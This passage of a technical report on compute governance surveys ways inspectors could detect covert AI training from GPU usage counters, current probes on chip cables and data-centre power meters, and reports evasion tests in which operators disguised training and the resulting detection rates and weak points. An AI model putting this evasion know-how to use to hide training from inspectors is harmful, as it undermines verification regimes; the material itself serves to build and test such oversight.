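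These scores are higher than the overall 98.2%, which is suspicious. This is probably partly because the researchers excluded only the chip from the training data, so the classifier had already learned from many of the same jobs on other hardware. The test therefore shows that the classifier can recognise familiar jobs on an unfamiliar chip, but an inspector facing a new chip would often face new jobs as well. Some of the chips were also closely related to others in the training data, such as the 40- and 80-gigabyte versions of the A100. However, accuracy was still 100% on the laptop chip, which was the only one of its generation.

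Variety in the training data seems to be essential. Classifiers trained on a single data-centre chip model were consistently more than 90% accurate on other data-centre models, but those trained on a single consumer model often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. All nine chip models came from NVIDIA, and nobody has shown that the method works on Google's TPUs or on chips from AMD, Huawei or Amazon, which have their own counters.

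### Results against disguised training

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators who try to fool them. Rahman and Tajdari ran such a test two months later, in five rounds. In each round they devised new ways to disguise training, measured how many got past the current classifier, and then retrained the classifier on them. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

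After retraining, the classifier detected every family in its training data. Its detection of new families was tested by leaving each family out of the training data in turn. Detection averaged 95.2% across the 18 families whose designers had no access to the classifier's inner workings, with individual families ranging from 59% to 100%.

In the last and hardest round, the evaders could examine the previous version of the classifier. They produced two families of evasions, and a retrained classifier that had not seen them detected an average of 43% of one and 87% of the other. The lower figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only three variants. Even so, a regulator would have good reason to keep its working classifier secret. The published classifier is useful for research, but if a regulator adopted it unchanged, evaders could test their methods against it in advance.

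Disguised jobs were much easier to catch when they ran on several GPUs, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips. The researchers attribute the result to traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, but none of their nine counters measures it. The classifier must have picked up side effects, such as changes in power or utilisation while chips wait for one another's data. It is not known whether those effects look the same in a cluster of ten thousand chips.

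The paper also concludes that disguising a frontier-scale run would cost too much to be worthwhile. That may well be right, but the paper leaves measuring how much performance evaders lose to future work, and without that measurement an inspector can't say what evasion would cost.

### Whether energy gives training away

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy use to become a more important sign as evaders learn to hide others. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so they argue that it also takes three times as much energy for the same number of tokens, however evaders disguise the job.

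Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, but an inspector can't use that ratio without knowing the number of tokens. Eight H100s running at 700 watts each for 37 hours use about 207 kilowatt-hours, whether they train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens or, at the same efficiency, run it on 3 billion. The extra arithmetic per token doesn't triple a chip's power draw either, because that draw has a maximum. It makes the job take longer, but an inspector can't use the duration to identify training without knowing how many tokens the job processed.

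Even a known token count may not be enough to classify a job, because the energy per token depends heavily on how efficiently the chip is working. An H100 training a 13-billion-weight model at 40% of the chip's top speed and drawing 700 watts uses about 0.14 joules per token. If the same chip generates text for a single user, each token takes nearly 8 milliseconds and, at an assumed 300 watts, about 2.4 joules, or 17 times as much as training. When enough users share each reading of the weights, the energy per token falls below that of training. An honest service could be at either end of this range. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adds that the energy per operation also varies with the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied, all of which the operator controls.

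The deployed version of the classifier works in two stages. The first uses every feature to decide whether a job is AI at all. The second separates training from inference using only the shape and rhythm of the readings. It ignores absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed so that it does not simply memorise the characteristics of particular chips and models. The second stage's good results are therefore evidence that training has a recognisable rhythm, but the argument that total energy reveals training needs separate evidence.

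Energy is more useful for checking a declaration. Suppose the operator of the eight-chip machine declares 1 billion tokens of large-batch inference, which should have taken about 69 kilowatt-hours, but the readings add up to 207 kilowatt-hours. The inspector would have good reason to ask what the rest was for. The operator could reply that the batches were small or that there were really 3 billion tokens, so the inspector would need evidence beyond the chip's counters to check the answer.

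### Making the readings trustworthy

A program on the host computer collects the readings, so even a perfect classifier fails if the operator forges or replays them. According to Monfared and colleagues, even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity, and a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates workload classification as deployable today in cooperative cloud settings. A cloud company that checks its customers runs the host itself, but Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on three protections when the operator is the one being inspected.

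The first safeguard is a protected reading path, so that the monitoring program gets each value from a source the operator's software cannot alter. The second is signed transmission. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip holds a private key that never leaves it, and the inspector receives the matching public key in advance. The chip signs its measurements with the private key, and the inspector uses the public key to confirm that they came from that chip and that nobody changed them on the way. Each message must also include a fresh random number chosen by the inspector, so that the operator cannot resend an old one. The third is verified monitoring software, because an operator who could replace the classifier might install one that labels everything as inference.

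Parts of all three exist, though mostly for other purposes.

| Protection | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reading path | Sensors on the chip, and firmware that the chip checks when it starts | A route from sensor to inspector that the operator cannot alter |
| Signed transmission | Keys built into the chip, and signed reports on its identity and firmware | Usage readings signed in the same way |
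| Verified monitoring software | Sealed-off virtual machines on the host processor | An approved monitor that an inspector can verify on the operator's machines |

Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that protected reading paths and verified monitoring firmware "do not yet exist". The signed reports are more developed. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists some of their contents, including the driver version, the firmware version and whether the chip's measurements match the expected values. An inspector could use the reports to confirm that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but they do not record how busy the chip has been.

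The nearest existing tool for protecting the monitoring software is confidential computing, which protects a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU's protections work only with a confidential virtual machine, which runs on the host processor and which even the system's administrators cannot read or alter. An inspector's monitor could in principle run inside one. Support for groups of chips is improving, and Intel now offers a service that can check up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in a single request, though this is easier than protecting one job that runs across thousands. Monfared and colleagues also point out that researchers have broken NVIDIA's version at low cost and that the company does not promise to stop advanced physical attacks. An operator keeps its chips in its own building, so it has the access and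 time to attempt such attacks.

The product closest to an inspector's monitor is Fleet Intelligence, a free NVIDIA service that streams usage readings from customers' machines to the company. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips only, it also uses signed evidence to check each chip's integrity, daily or on demand. In its description of the service, NVIDIA mentions signatures for this evidence but not for the usage readings, which come from a program on the customer's own host. NVIDIA first presented the service as optional, but Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that it will be mandatory for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. The stated purpose of the requirement is to verify the chips' locations and identities. The service already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

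For such a service to provide trustworthy usage readings as well as chip identity, the chips or their firmware would probably have to change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms for measuring computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the chips in use. Until then, a regulator that does not trust the operator needs its own instruments, such as external probes that measure a chip's current.

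## Measuring a chip's current with the inspector's own probe

An inspector can measure a chip's current with a coil of wire clamped around its supply cables. In 2026 researchers tried this in two ways on the same model of chip. Gargiulo and Kulp built a classifier that sorts jobs into training, inference and non-AI work. Kimpson checked whether a chip was running only the work its operator had declared (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Both methods were highly accurate in the laboratory, on single chips running language models far smaller than frontier models.

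### From the cable to the inspector's computer

An electric current creates a magnetic field around the cable that carries it. When the current changes, so does the field, and a changing field produces a small voltage in a nearby coil. Both experiments relied on a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that goes around a cable without cutting it or touching the metal inside. The coil's voltage v is

v = M × dI/dt,

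where I is the current, dI/dt is how fast it changes, and M is a constant that depends on the coil's dimensions. Electronics in the probe add up the voltage over time to recover the current.

A steady current produces no voltage in the coil, so the coil cannot measure it. GPUs run on direct current, and the probe in both experiments does not register changes slower than about 34 cycles per second. It therefore can't measure a chip's average power or its energy use over a day, or directly detect a training step that lasts a second. But a working chip's current fluctuates hundreds or thousands of times a second, and the fluctuations grow and shrink as the job moves between phases. Gargiulo and Kulp calculated the strength of these fluctuations over intervals of 2 milliseconds, and the slow rhythm of training appears in the resulting curve, which engineers call the envelope.

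The signal goes from the coil to a digitiser, which turns it into numbers, and then to the inspector's own computer. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a reading from an off-chip sensor reaches the inspector without passing through any chip or software that the operator controls. By contrast, the usage counters that Rahman and Tajdari collected come from a program on the operator's host computer. To change the probe's reading, an operator has to change what the chip does or tamper with the probe.

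The chip in both experiments was an H200 NVL, a plug-in card that NVIDIA rates at up to 600 watts. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped the coil around all the positive wires in the card's auxiliary supply, so that it measured their combined current. Each recording lasted five seconds and contained nearly 49 million readings, or almost 10 million a second. In that time, nine counters that report once a second would give an inspector 45 readings.

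Most of that speed was unnecessary. Nearly all of the signal from AI jobs lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. A slower digitiser is cheaper, and an operator might object to it less, because a fast trace of the current could expose trade secrets. Other researchers have already worked out models' architectures from GPUs' magnetic emissions. Neither experiment measured how much a slow trace would reveal.

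### The dip at the end of a training step

The phases of a job are visible in a chip's power draw. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded power readings from the chips' own sensors ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. In fine-tuning, each forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven one. When the job pauses to save a copy of its weights, power drops to a much lower level.

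Inference can also produce a regular pattern in the current. The chip draws more power while it processes prompts and less during the longer stretch when it generates text. If a service handles a fixed number of requests of similar length at once, they finish at about the same time and new ones replace them together, so the pattern repeats. An inspector therefore can't conclude from a regular pattern alone that the chip is training.

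The optimizer update is more distinctive. The envelope stays fairly flat during the forward and backward passes and falls sharply for a moment during the update. Gargiulo and Kulp measure the fall as

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope ÷ median of the envelope).

A flat recording has a depth close to 0, and one in which the signal briefly vanishes has a depth close to 1. To identify an update, the classifier requires a depth above about 0.3 to 0.5, depending on its version.

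The signal is also weak when the chip is idle, so the rule also uses the frequencies that remain at the bottom of the dip. During an update, most of the remaining signal is below 10,000 cycles per second. When the chip is idle, the probe picks up mainly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500,000 cycles per second. In some recordings, the update took up only about 1% of the five seconds, or roughly 50 milliseconds, which is far too brief for counters that report once a second.

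The dip comes only once per training step, and steps can be long. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure each of their training recordings contained at least one complete update, sometimes by shrinking the job. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each step took about 6.2 seconds when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights. At that pace, about 20% of five-second recordings would contain no update, so an inspector of large training runs would need to record for longer.

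### A classifier built from 930 recordings

Of the 930 ordinary recordings, 680 are of 17 open language models with between 4 and 21 billion weights. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each model ten times doing inference and ten times doing each of three common kinds of training. The other 250 are of 25 non-AI workloads, each recorded ten times. Most of these workloads are single operations, such as sorting numbers, copying memory or computing a Fourier transform, and one is an idle chip. Some, such as plain matrix multiplication, are also components of AI workloads, which makes them harder to tell apart from AI. None is a complete program like those a data centre might run for a film studio or a physics laboratory.

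The classifier is a two-stage random forest like that of Rahman and Tajdari. It uses 30 features of each recording, 22 of which describe how the signal is spread across low and high frequencies. None depends on the signal's absolute strength. On language models absent from its training data, the classifier reached 97% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.955.

Macro-F1 guards against a weakness of accuracy, which can look good when one class is much larger than the rest. Here 510 of the 930 recordings were training, so a program that always answered "training" would be right 54.8% of the time. The F1 score of a class combines its precision, the share of recordings with that label that really belong to the class, and its recall, the share of the class that the program finds:

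F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work, so each class counts equally whatever its size. The program that always outputs "training" would score 0.71 on training and 0 on the other two, for a macro-F1 of 0.24. A macro-F1 of 0.955 means that every class scored at least about 0.87.

Kimpson later analysed the same recordings with slightly fewer features and at a fiftieth of the sampling rate, and got an accuracy of 91% and a macro-F1 of 0.89. The basic finding holds, although the exact figures depend on how an inspector processes the signal.

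When Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training as inference, a classifier that had not been trained on the disguise detected between 48% and 100% of it. Adding the dip rule raised detection to at least 98%. The disguise also cut training speed by between 28% and 69% in the cases they report. They set the dip rule's threshold so that it would flag none of their ordinary inference and non-AI recordings, but the rule added some false alarms on recordings they had held back from this calibration.

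A more basic gap is that the classifier had no examples of text generation, which takes up much of a chatbot's working time. All the inference recordings show a chip only processing prompts of 512 tokens, in the same batch sizes as training. Prompt processing resembles the forward pass of training, so telling these recordings from training was a demanding test in one respect.

### Learning what declared work looks like

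An inspector can also learn what the permitted work looks like and flag everything else, as Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code and confirm that the chips were running the permitted work, such as an inference service for one particular model. They would record the chips' activity during that work. Afterwards they would no longer need the code and would only check whether the activity still matched the recordings.

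Scher and Thiergart expect references to be harder to cheat than a general classifier, because hidden training would have to look like one specific job instead of just looking unlike training. They also expect a chip's activity to be much the same whatever users ask. Inspectors could therefore make the recordings while the model answered harmless questions about sport, and use them later when it handled secret material. Most large-scale inference probably involves a small number of popular models, which would keep the list of references short.

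The drawback is that inspectors need access to some of the most sensitive code a company or state has. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their home country. If AI is advancing quickly, the secrets they learn might be out of date within months or a couple of years.

Kimpson appears to have run the first test of this idea with a sensor outside the chip, recording 23.4 hours of current while a small language model with 168 million parameters trained, ran inference or sat idle. The declared work consisted of processing prompts, generating text and being idle. The check works in four steps:

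1. Software cuts the recordings into five-second windows and calculates 25 features for each.
2. An isolation forest learns from 680 windows of declared work, a little under an hour in all. Each of its 500 trees divides the windows at random points until they are separate. An unusual window takes fewer divisions to separate, and this gives it a high score.
3. Separate recordings of declared work determine how high a score has to be before the software flags a window.
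4. The monitor scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when it has flagged three out of five in a row.

The reference contains no examples of training. Kimpson then ran the monitor over a day of new recordings in which 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to 4 minutes, interrupted the declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected all the other 188. In the 141 episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds after the first training step. That is close to the fastest the alarm rule allows, since it needs three flagged windows that start a second apart. An alarm was already on when the other 47 episodes began.

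In other tests, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under five kinds of disguise. But Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the monitor or include the one that had worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is limited evidence about the alarm rate during inference, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came. The chip generated text for only 28 minutes and processed no prompts. With no alarms in those 28 minutes, Kimpson can rule out only a rate above 6.3 an hour, at 95% confidence. Commercial operators try to keep their chips busy, so the rate during real inference matters far more than the rate at idle, and even a low rate would produce many alarms across a large cluster.

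### What each approach has to know beforehand

A general classifier and a reference need different preparation, and their alarms mean different things.

| | General classifier | Reference for declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed beforehand | Labelled recordings of training, inference and other work, and ideally of disguised training | Trustworthy recordings of every declared job |
| Where the inspector makes them | On the inspector's own chips | On the operator's chips, with temporary access to the code |
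| What has to stay the same | Signals must look alike on both parties' chips and software | Declared jobs must look alike from one day to the next |
| What an alarm means | The job resembles training | The job differs from the declared work |

A classifier is easier to start with, because the inspector can build it without visiting the operator, but it may have to judge permitted jobs unlike any it has learned from. Kimpson built two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and recipe and tried them on the new recordings. Neither flagged any text generation as training. The version that had learned only from ordinary jobs wrongly flagged 2.4% of prompt processing as training, while the version that had also learned from disguised training flagged 100% of it. The two laboratories sampled and filtered the current differently, which may partly explain the errors. Even so, an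 inspector choosing between the two versions could not have known which would lead them to accuse an honest operator.

A classifier does much better if it has learned from the chip it monitors. Kimpson trained one on examples of both the declared work and training from the same H200, and it also detected all 188 episodes. It raised three alarms during the 28 minutes of text generation, while the reference raised none, but 28 minutes is too short to establish which is better. However, a classifier that needs recordings of the operator's declared work loses its main practical advantage.

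As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors record the permitted jobs on their own hardware, where the operator cannot interfere with the recordings. But those recordings would have to match recordings of the same jobs on the operator's chips, and neither experiment tested this.

A reference seems better suited to a treaty that requires states to declare all large-scale work, since any undeclared job is already a breach. A classifier would work better for a cloud company that only wants to know whether a customer is training, because its customers may run almost anything and don't have to declare their jobs.

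### When the reference is incomplete

The monitor recognises only the jobs recorded in its reference. When Kimpson left idle time out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, even though the operator had declared idle time. In another test, with prompt processing left out, it flagged every window of prompt processing. The same could happen to an honest operator if inspectors forgot to record one of the declared jobs. The inspectors would notice the constant alarms and could then record the missing job. An untrustworthy reference is more dangerous, because it can make the monitor miss training without raising any alarm.

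Inspectors therefore have to control the recording sessions, and they need more than one. A reference made from about four minutes of text generation flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of text generation on other days. The full reference, which Kimpson recorded over several days, flagged only 0.6% of text generation on the test day. The two references were tested with different flagging rules, so their results are only roughly comparable, but they still suggest that the current varies from day to day even when the job stays the same.

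Kimpson also advises inspectors to test the monitor by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off. Operators often change their models and software, and each new kind of job may need another recording session with access to the code. Kimpson did not test how much more work it takes to maintain a reference when an operator runs dozens of models under varying load.

An alarm shows that the chip did something unfamiliar, but not what it was. The monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time on undeclared non-AI work, although its scores fell in the same range as those for training. It also raised alarms over a run that went through every step of training and then discarded the updates, so an alarm doesn't even establish that a model changed. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which opens an inquiry and may turn out to have an innocent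 cause. An agreement would have to specify in advance what inspectors may look at after an alarm.

### From one card to a data centre

Both experiments used an H200 NVL owned by Amodo Design, so nobody yet knows how well either method works on other chips. The language models were small enough to train on a single card. Frontier developers spread each training step over thousands of chips, which could make training easier or harder to recognise.

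The card was easy to measure because most of its power arrives through separate cables, though the probe missed any current the card drew through its slot. NVIDIA also sells the H200 as a module that plugs into a shared circuit board, which is the usual arrangement in large training clusters. To measure the module, an inspector would need to attach the probe somewhere else, and neither experiment tried this.

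A Rogowski coil costs $150, according to Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, an undated funding proposal for follow-up work to Rahman and Tajdari. The proposal would combine the coil with other sensors, including a $400 thermal camera and $10 microphones. At that price, coils for 10,000 chips would cost $1.5 million, much less than the chips themselves. The data would be a larger burden, because each probe produces about 35 gigabytes a day at the rate Kimpson used. An inspector would probably want to reduce the signal to a few features on the spot.

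Physical access is likely to be the main obstacle. Someone has to fit a probe to every chip the inspector wants to monitor and then stop the operator from touching it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority will have to monitor continuously on site to do this. Baker and colleagues say inspectors could add such sensors to existing chips, but suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures still have to be developed and manufactured.

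Even a better meter might not show how much computation a chip has done. Kimpson and colleagues studied this on A100s, assuming a perfect meter that also measures steady power. In the worst case, an inspector with such a meter could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because a chip performs more operations per second in some formats than in others. Under the strictest conditions they considered, in which the inspector could also re-run the declared work, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9%. The current is therefore more useful for recognising a job than for measuring its size. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines the use of a single meter on a whole data centre's supply, which would at least spare the inspector from fitting a probe to each chip.

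## Reading the power meter of a whole data centre

A power meter on a data centre's supply cable measures thousands of chips at once, and an inspector could install one without opening any servers. The inspector could use it to detect a large training run or to estimate how much computation took place. The meter is much better suited to detection, because large training runs make a building's power rise and fall so strongly that grid operators already worry about it. Estimating computation is harder because the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of it.

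### A cycle that thousands of chips share

Chips that train a model together usually have to combine their gradients at every step, and none can start the next step until they have all finished exchanging data. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that the chips draw close to their maximum power while they compute and can fall close to idle while they communicate.

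Because the chips in a training job switch between computing and communicating together, their power swings add up. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for steadier power supplies, gives the example of a 50,000-GPU job that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. The combined fluctuation of 10,000 chips is 10,000 times that of one chip if they fluctuate in step, but only about 100 times if they fluctuate independently, because independent fluctuations mostly cancel out. Training can therefore be easier to see in a building's power than in a single chip's. On one A100, which had no other chips to wait for, the training cycle changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

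In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded power ten times a second while fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on between 8 and 64 H100s. The fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of machines, as expected if the chips' power draw rises and falls together.

The cycle often takes about a second. In one large production job, Choukse and colleagues found most of the power fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models training power to study its effects on the grid. It assumes 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second, with the chips computing for 55–80% of each cycle and power falling by an average of 30% for the rest. This drop is much smaller than the 80% in the *EasyRider* example, perhaps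 because many developers overlap some of the communication with computation.

### Following a frequency that drifts

An inspector can look for the training cycle by calculating the recording's spectrum, which shows how strong the fluctuations are at each frequency. A perfectly regular cycle would produce a narrow peak that is easy to find. Real training is less regular because no step can finish until the slowest chip does, so one overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. Each slowdown moves the peak to a lower frequency, and in the spectrum of a long recording the peak spreads out until it is hard to see.

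*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham published in October 2026, follows the moving peak with a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

1. Software cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long.
2. In each frame, it measures the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
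3. It searches for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each.
4. It raises an alarm if the path's score is above a threshold.

The score rewards paths that stay on strong frequencies and penalises those that jump around:

V = (sum of L over all frames − total number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames.

Here L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chosen frequency's strength to the median strength in that frame. A frequency about 2.7 times as strong as the median adds one point to the path's score, and moving to the neighbouring frequency subtracts one point. A path that follows a strong peak as it drifts can therefore still score well, but one that follows noise gains little. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one quickly because, at each frame, it keeps only the best path so far to each of the 23 frequencies.

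Inference should not produce such a peak, because modern services add and remove requests at every step of text generation, which spreads the fluctuations over many frequencies. The software finds a best path in any recording, but in the paper's example of inference that path scored only 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

### Results in simulated data centres

The researchers had no recordings from a real data centre's meter, so they simulated them. In one set of 200 five-minute recordings, a large training run used 90% of the AI power and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest. In another 200, inference replaced the large run. They set the threshold so that no more than two of the 200 recordings without the large run triggered an alarm, a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

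At that rate, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs when the meter sampled at 2 Hz (twice a second) or faster. It found 96% in the simulations with the most drift and every run in those with moderate drift. A simpler test that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency found 98% of runs without drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The tracker also found every run when the large run's share of the power fell to 20%, which is encouraging for buildings that host many jobs.

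A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would mean about three false alarms a day. For longer monitoring, the researchers convert each recording's score into a number that averages 1 when there is no large training run, multiply these numbers together, and raise an alarm if the product reaches 1,000. If the recordings are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the inspector watches. A recording that outscores all 5,000 in the reference set multiplies the product by about 35, so two of them are enough for an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms. It missed 13% of day-long training runs under the strongest disguise tested, but in experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, that disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same loss.

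The simulated training is more believable than the simulated inference. Ko and Zhu's training model takes its settings from published measurements, although they note that real data from the newest data centres are not public. The researchers had to build their own inference model and have not checked it against measured power. If real services fluctuate more regularly than this model assumes, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%. An inspector would do better to set the threshold using the building's own meter readings from periods without large training runs, but would need some other way to establish that no such runs were under way.

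The 96% is weaker evidence for the largest training runs, which most proposed rules are about, because those runs may have longer power cycles than the simulated ones. The tracker looks for cycles lasting 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and each simulated large run had a typical cycle of 0.7 to 2 seconds. Choukse and colleagues report that power drops can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job, and Scher and Thiergart estimate 6.2 seconds per step for Llama 3.1 405B. A long step may contain shorter cycles that the tracker would detect. If it doesn't, the inspector would have to search lower frequencies with longer frames, which the researchers suggest but did not test.

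### Choosing a meter and where to put it

The meter can be far slower than a probe on a single chip, but ordinary electricity records are too slow. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, which would average together hundreds of training steps. Even a one-second average is too long because it hides a one-second cycle, and in the simulations it cut the detection rate to 32%. The tracker worked well when each reading was averaged over half a second or less.

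Two readings a second is the bare minimum. At that rate, a meter cannot properly record anything faster than one cycle per second. Faster cycles appear in the data as slower ones, and the tracker detects them at the slower rate. Many meters filter out fast fluctuations to prevent this, and with such a filter the inspector would need about 3.4 readings a second. Even twenty readings a second would add up to only 1.7 million numbers a day, or a few megabytes, far less than a current probe produces for a single chip.

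The position of the meter may matter more than its speed, because data centres are starting to smooth their power to protect the grid. Repeated swings in power can make power stations' turbines vibrate and cause oscillations along transmission lines. A utility may therefore limit how strongly a data centre's power fluctuates, for example between 0.1 and 20 cycles per second. That range includes every frequency the tracker searches, so smoothing to meet the limit could remove the signal an inspector wants to detect.

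NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies that store 65 joules per GPU, charging when the chips draw little power and discharging when they draw a lot. When NVIDIA tested the supplies while training a language model, they largely eliminated fluctuations on the grid side and cut peak demand by 30%. *EasyRider* proposes hardware that would spread an 80% drop in a rack's power over tens of seconds.

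A meter at the building's entrance could therefore show an almost flat line during a training run that nobody is trying to hide. The inspector can avoid this by placing the meter between the energy storage and the chips, where the load has not yet been smoothed. If the storage is in a separate room, one more meter may be enough. In the NVIDIA design, the storage is inside each rack, so the inspector would also need meters inside the racks and would lose much of the convenience of a single instrument.

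### Other loads with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a periodic schedule, and training is only one possible cause. The researchers simulated five non-training loads with similar cycles, including an inference service whose requests arrived in regular bursts and a program unrelated to AI. They tested these loads on three classifiers that use more information than the tracker's score. Each classifier labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time.

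Chips can also cause regular cycles in power draw themselves. On a real A100, the researchers found a cycle at 0.31–0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management and appeared whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large data centre, because the cards' cycles are not synchronised. Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of frequencies that their instruments produce and discard signals that match. An inspector could make a similar list for each building, given enough access to test its hardware.

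Innocent AI work may be harder to exclude. A company that runs a model over millions of documents overnight may process them in equal batches, pausing after each to transfer data. A group of machines that only processes prompts may do the same. If two jobs draw power in the same pattern, no analysis of the power reading can tell them apart, however fast or accurate the meter.

Many proposed rules restrict training only above a certain amount of computation, so a company could lawfully fine-tune models all day, and the tracker would detect those cycles too. The inspector therefore also has to know how much computation a run uses to tell whether it is permitted.

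### From watts to operations

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors add up the computation in all declared jobs and compare it with an estimate from power meters. An excess would suggest undeclared work. The estimate rests on a simple equation:

P = rF + P₀,

where P is power in watts, r is the energy used per operation in joules, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is overhead, the power drawn for everything except the computation itself.

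Suppose a chip draws 400 watts, of which 100 go to overhead and 300 to computation. If each operation takes 1 picojoule, a trillionth of a joule, the chip performs 300 ÷ 10⁻¹² = 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If each takes 2 picojoules, it performs 1.5 × 10¹⁴. The meter reads 400 watts in both cases. Watching for longer does not help, because after a day the inspector still cannot tell whether the chip performed 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations or 1.3 × 10¹⁹.

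This twofold uncertainty is realistic. In the companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on an A100 and measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation in a 16-bit format. Most of that variation came from the numbers being multiplied, which determine how many of the chip's transistors switch. Across all the formats they tried, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. An inspector who does not know the format can therefore learn very little about the number of operations from energy alone.

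Overhead is uncertain too. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 watts for an idle H100, excluding cooling. According to Ko and Zhu, cooling, networking and storage take 40–50% of the electricity in a typical data centre. A constant overhead does not interfere with detection, because the tracker uses only fluctuations in power. But an estimate of the amount of computation changes with every watt wrongly counted as overhead or as computation.

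A power reading is more useful for checking how many chips a building contains. In what Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, the inspector works out what the declared chips should draw and compares that with the meter reading. In Vercellino and colleagues' cluster, the processors in a machine with four H100s can draw up to 3,520 watts, so 10,000 H100s in such machines would need at most 8.8 megawatts, plus some power for other parts. If the computing halls steadily drew 15 megawatts, the inspector would have good reason to ask the operator to explain the difference. A reading below the maximum proves much less, since few chips run at full power all the time.

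### How much undeclared computation a meter can rule out

Kimpson and colleagues calculated the largest amount of undeclared computation that would be consistent with a chip's energy use. They assumed a perfect meter, and they also assumed that the declared work really ran, in the declared format. An honest operator's energy use could fall anywhere within a certain range, so the inspector cannot treat a reading in that range as suspicious. The wider the range, the more undeclared work it could contain:

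undeclared operations per second ≤ (D × uncertainty in r + uncertainty in P₀) ÷ r_min,

where D is the declared number of operations per second and r_min is the least energy that an undeclared operation could use. Undeclared work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit format. Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of that, the case in which the limit on undeclared work is loosest. This work could use anywhere from 144 to 287 watts, a range of 143 watts, and the overhead is uncertain by another 41, for a total uncertainty of 184 watts. The least energy any operation used in the experiments was 0.51 picojoules. At that rate, 184 watts could support about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ undeclared operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared 16-bit format.

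This worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favourable value at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. Using the speeds that the researchers' own test programs reached, instead of NVIDIA's published maximums, lowers the figure from 1.16 to 0.91. But in a laboratory test, the researchers ran undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while its energy use stayed within the range that an inspector would have to accept. For this chip, the true limit is between 0.41 and 1.16.

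### Why the bound narrows

The bound falls when the inspector learns more about the declared work or can justify assumptions about the undeclared work. Each row of the table adds one condition to those in the rows above it.

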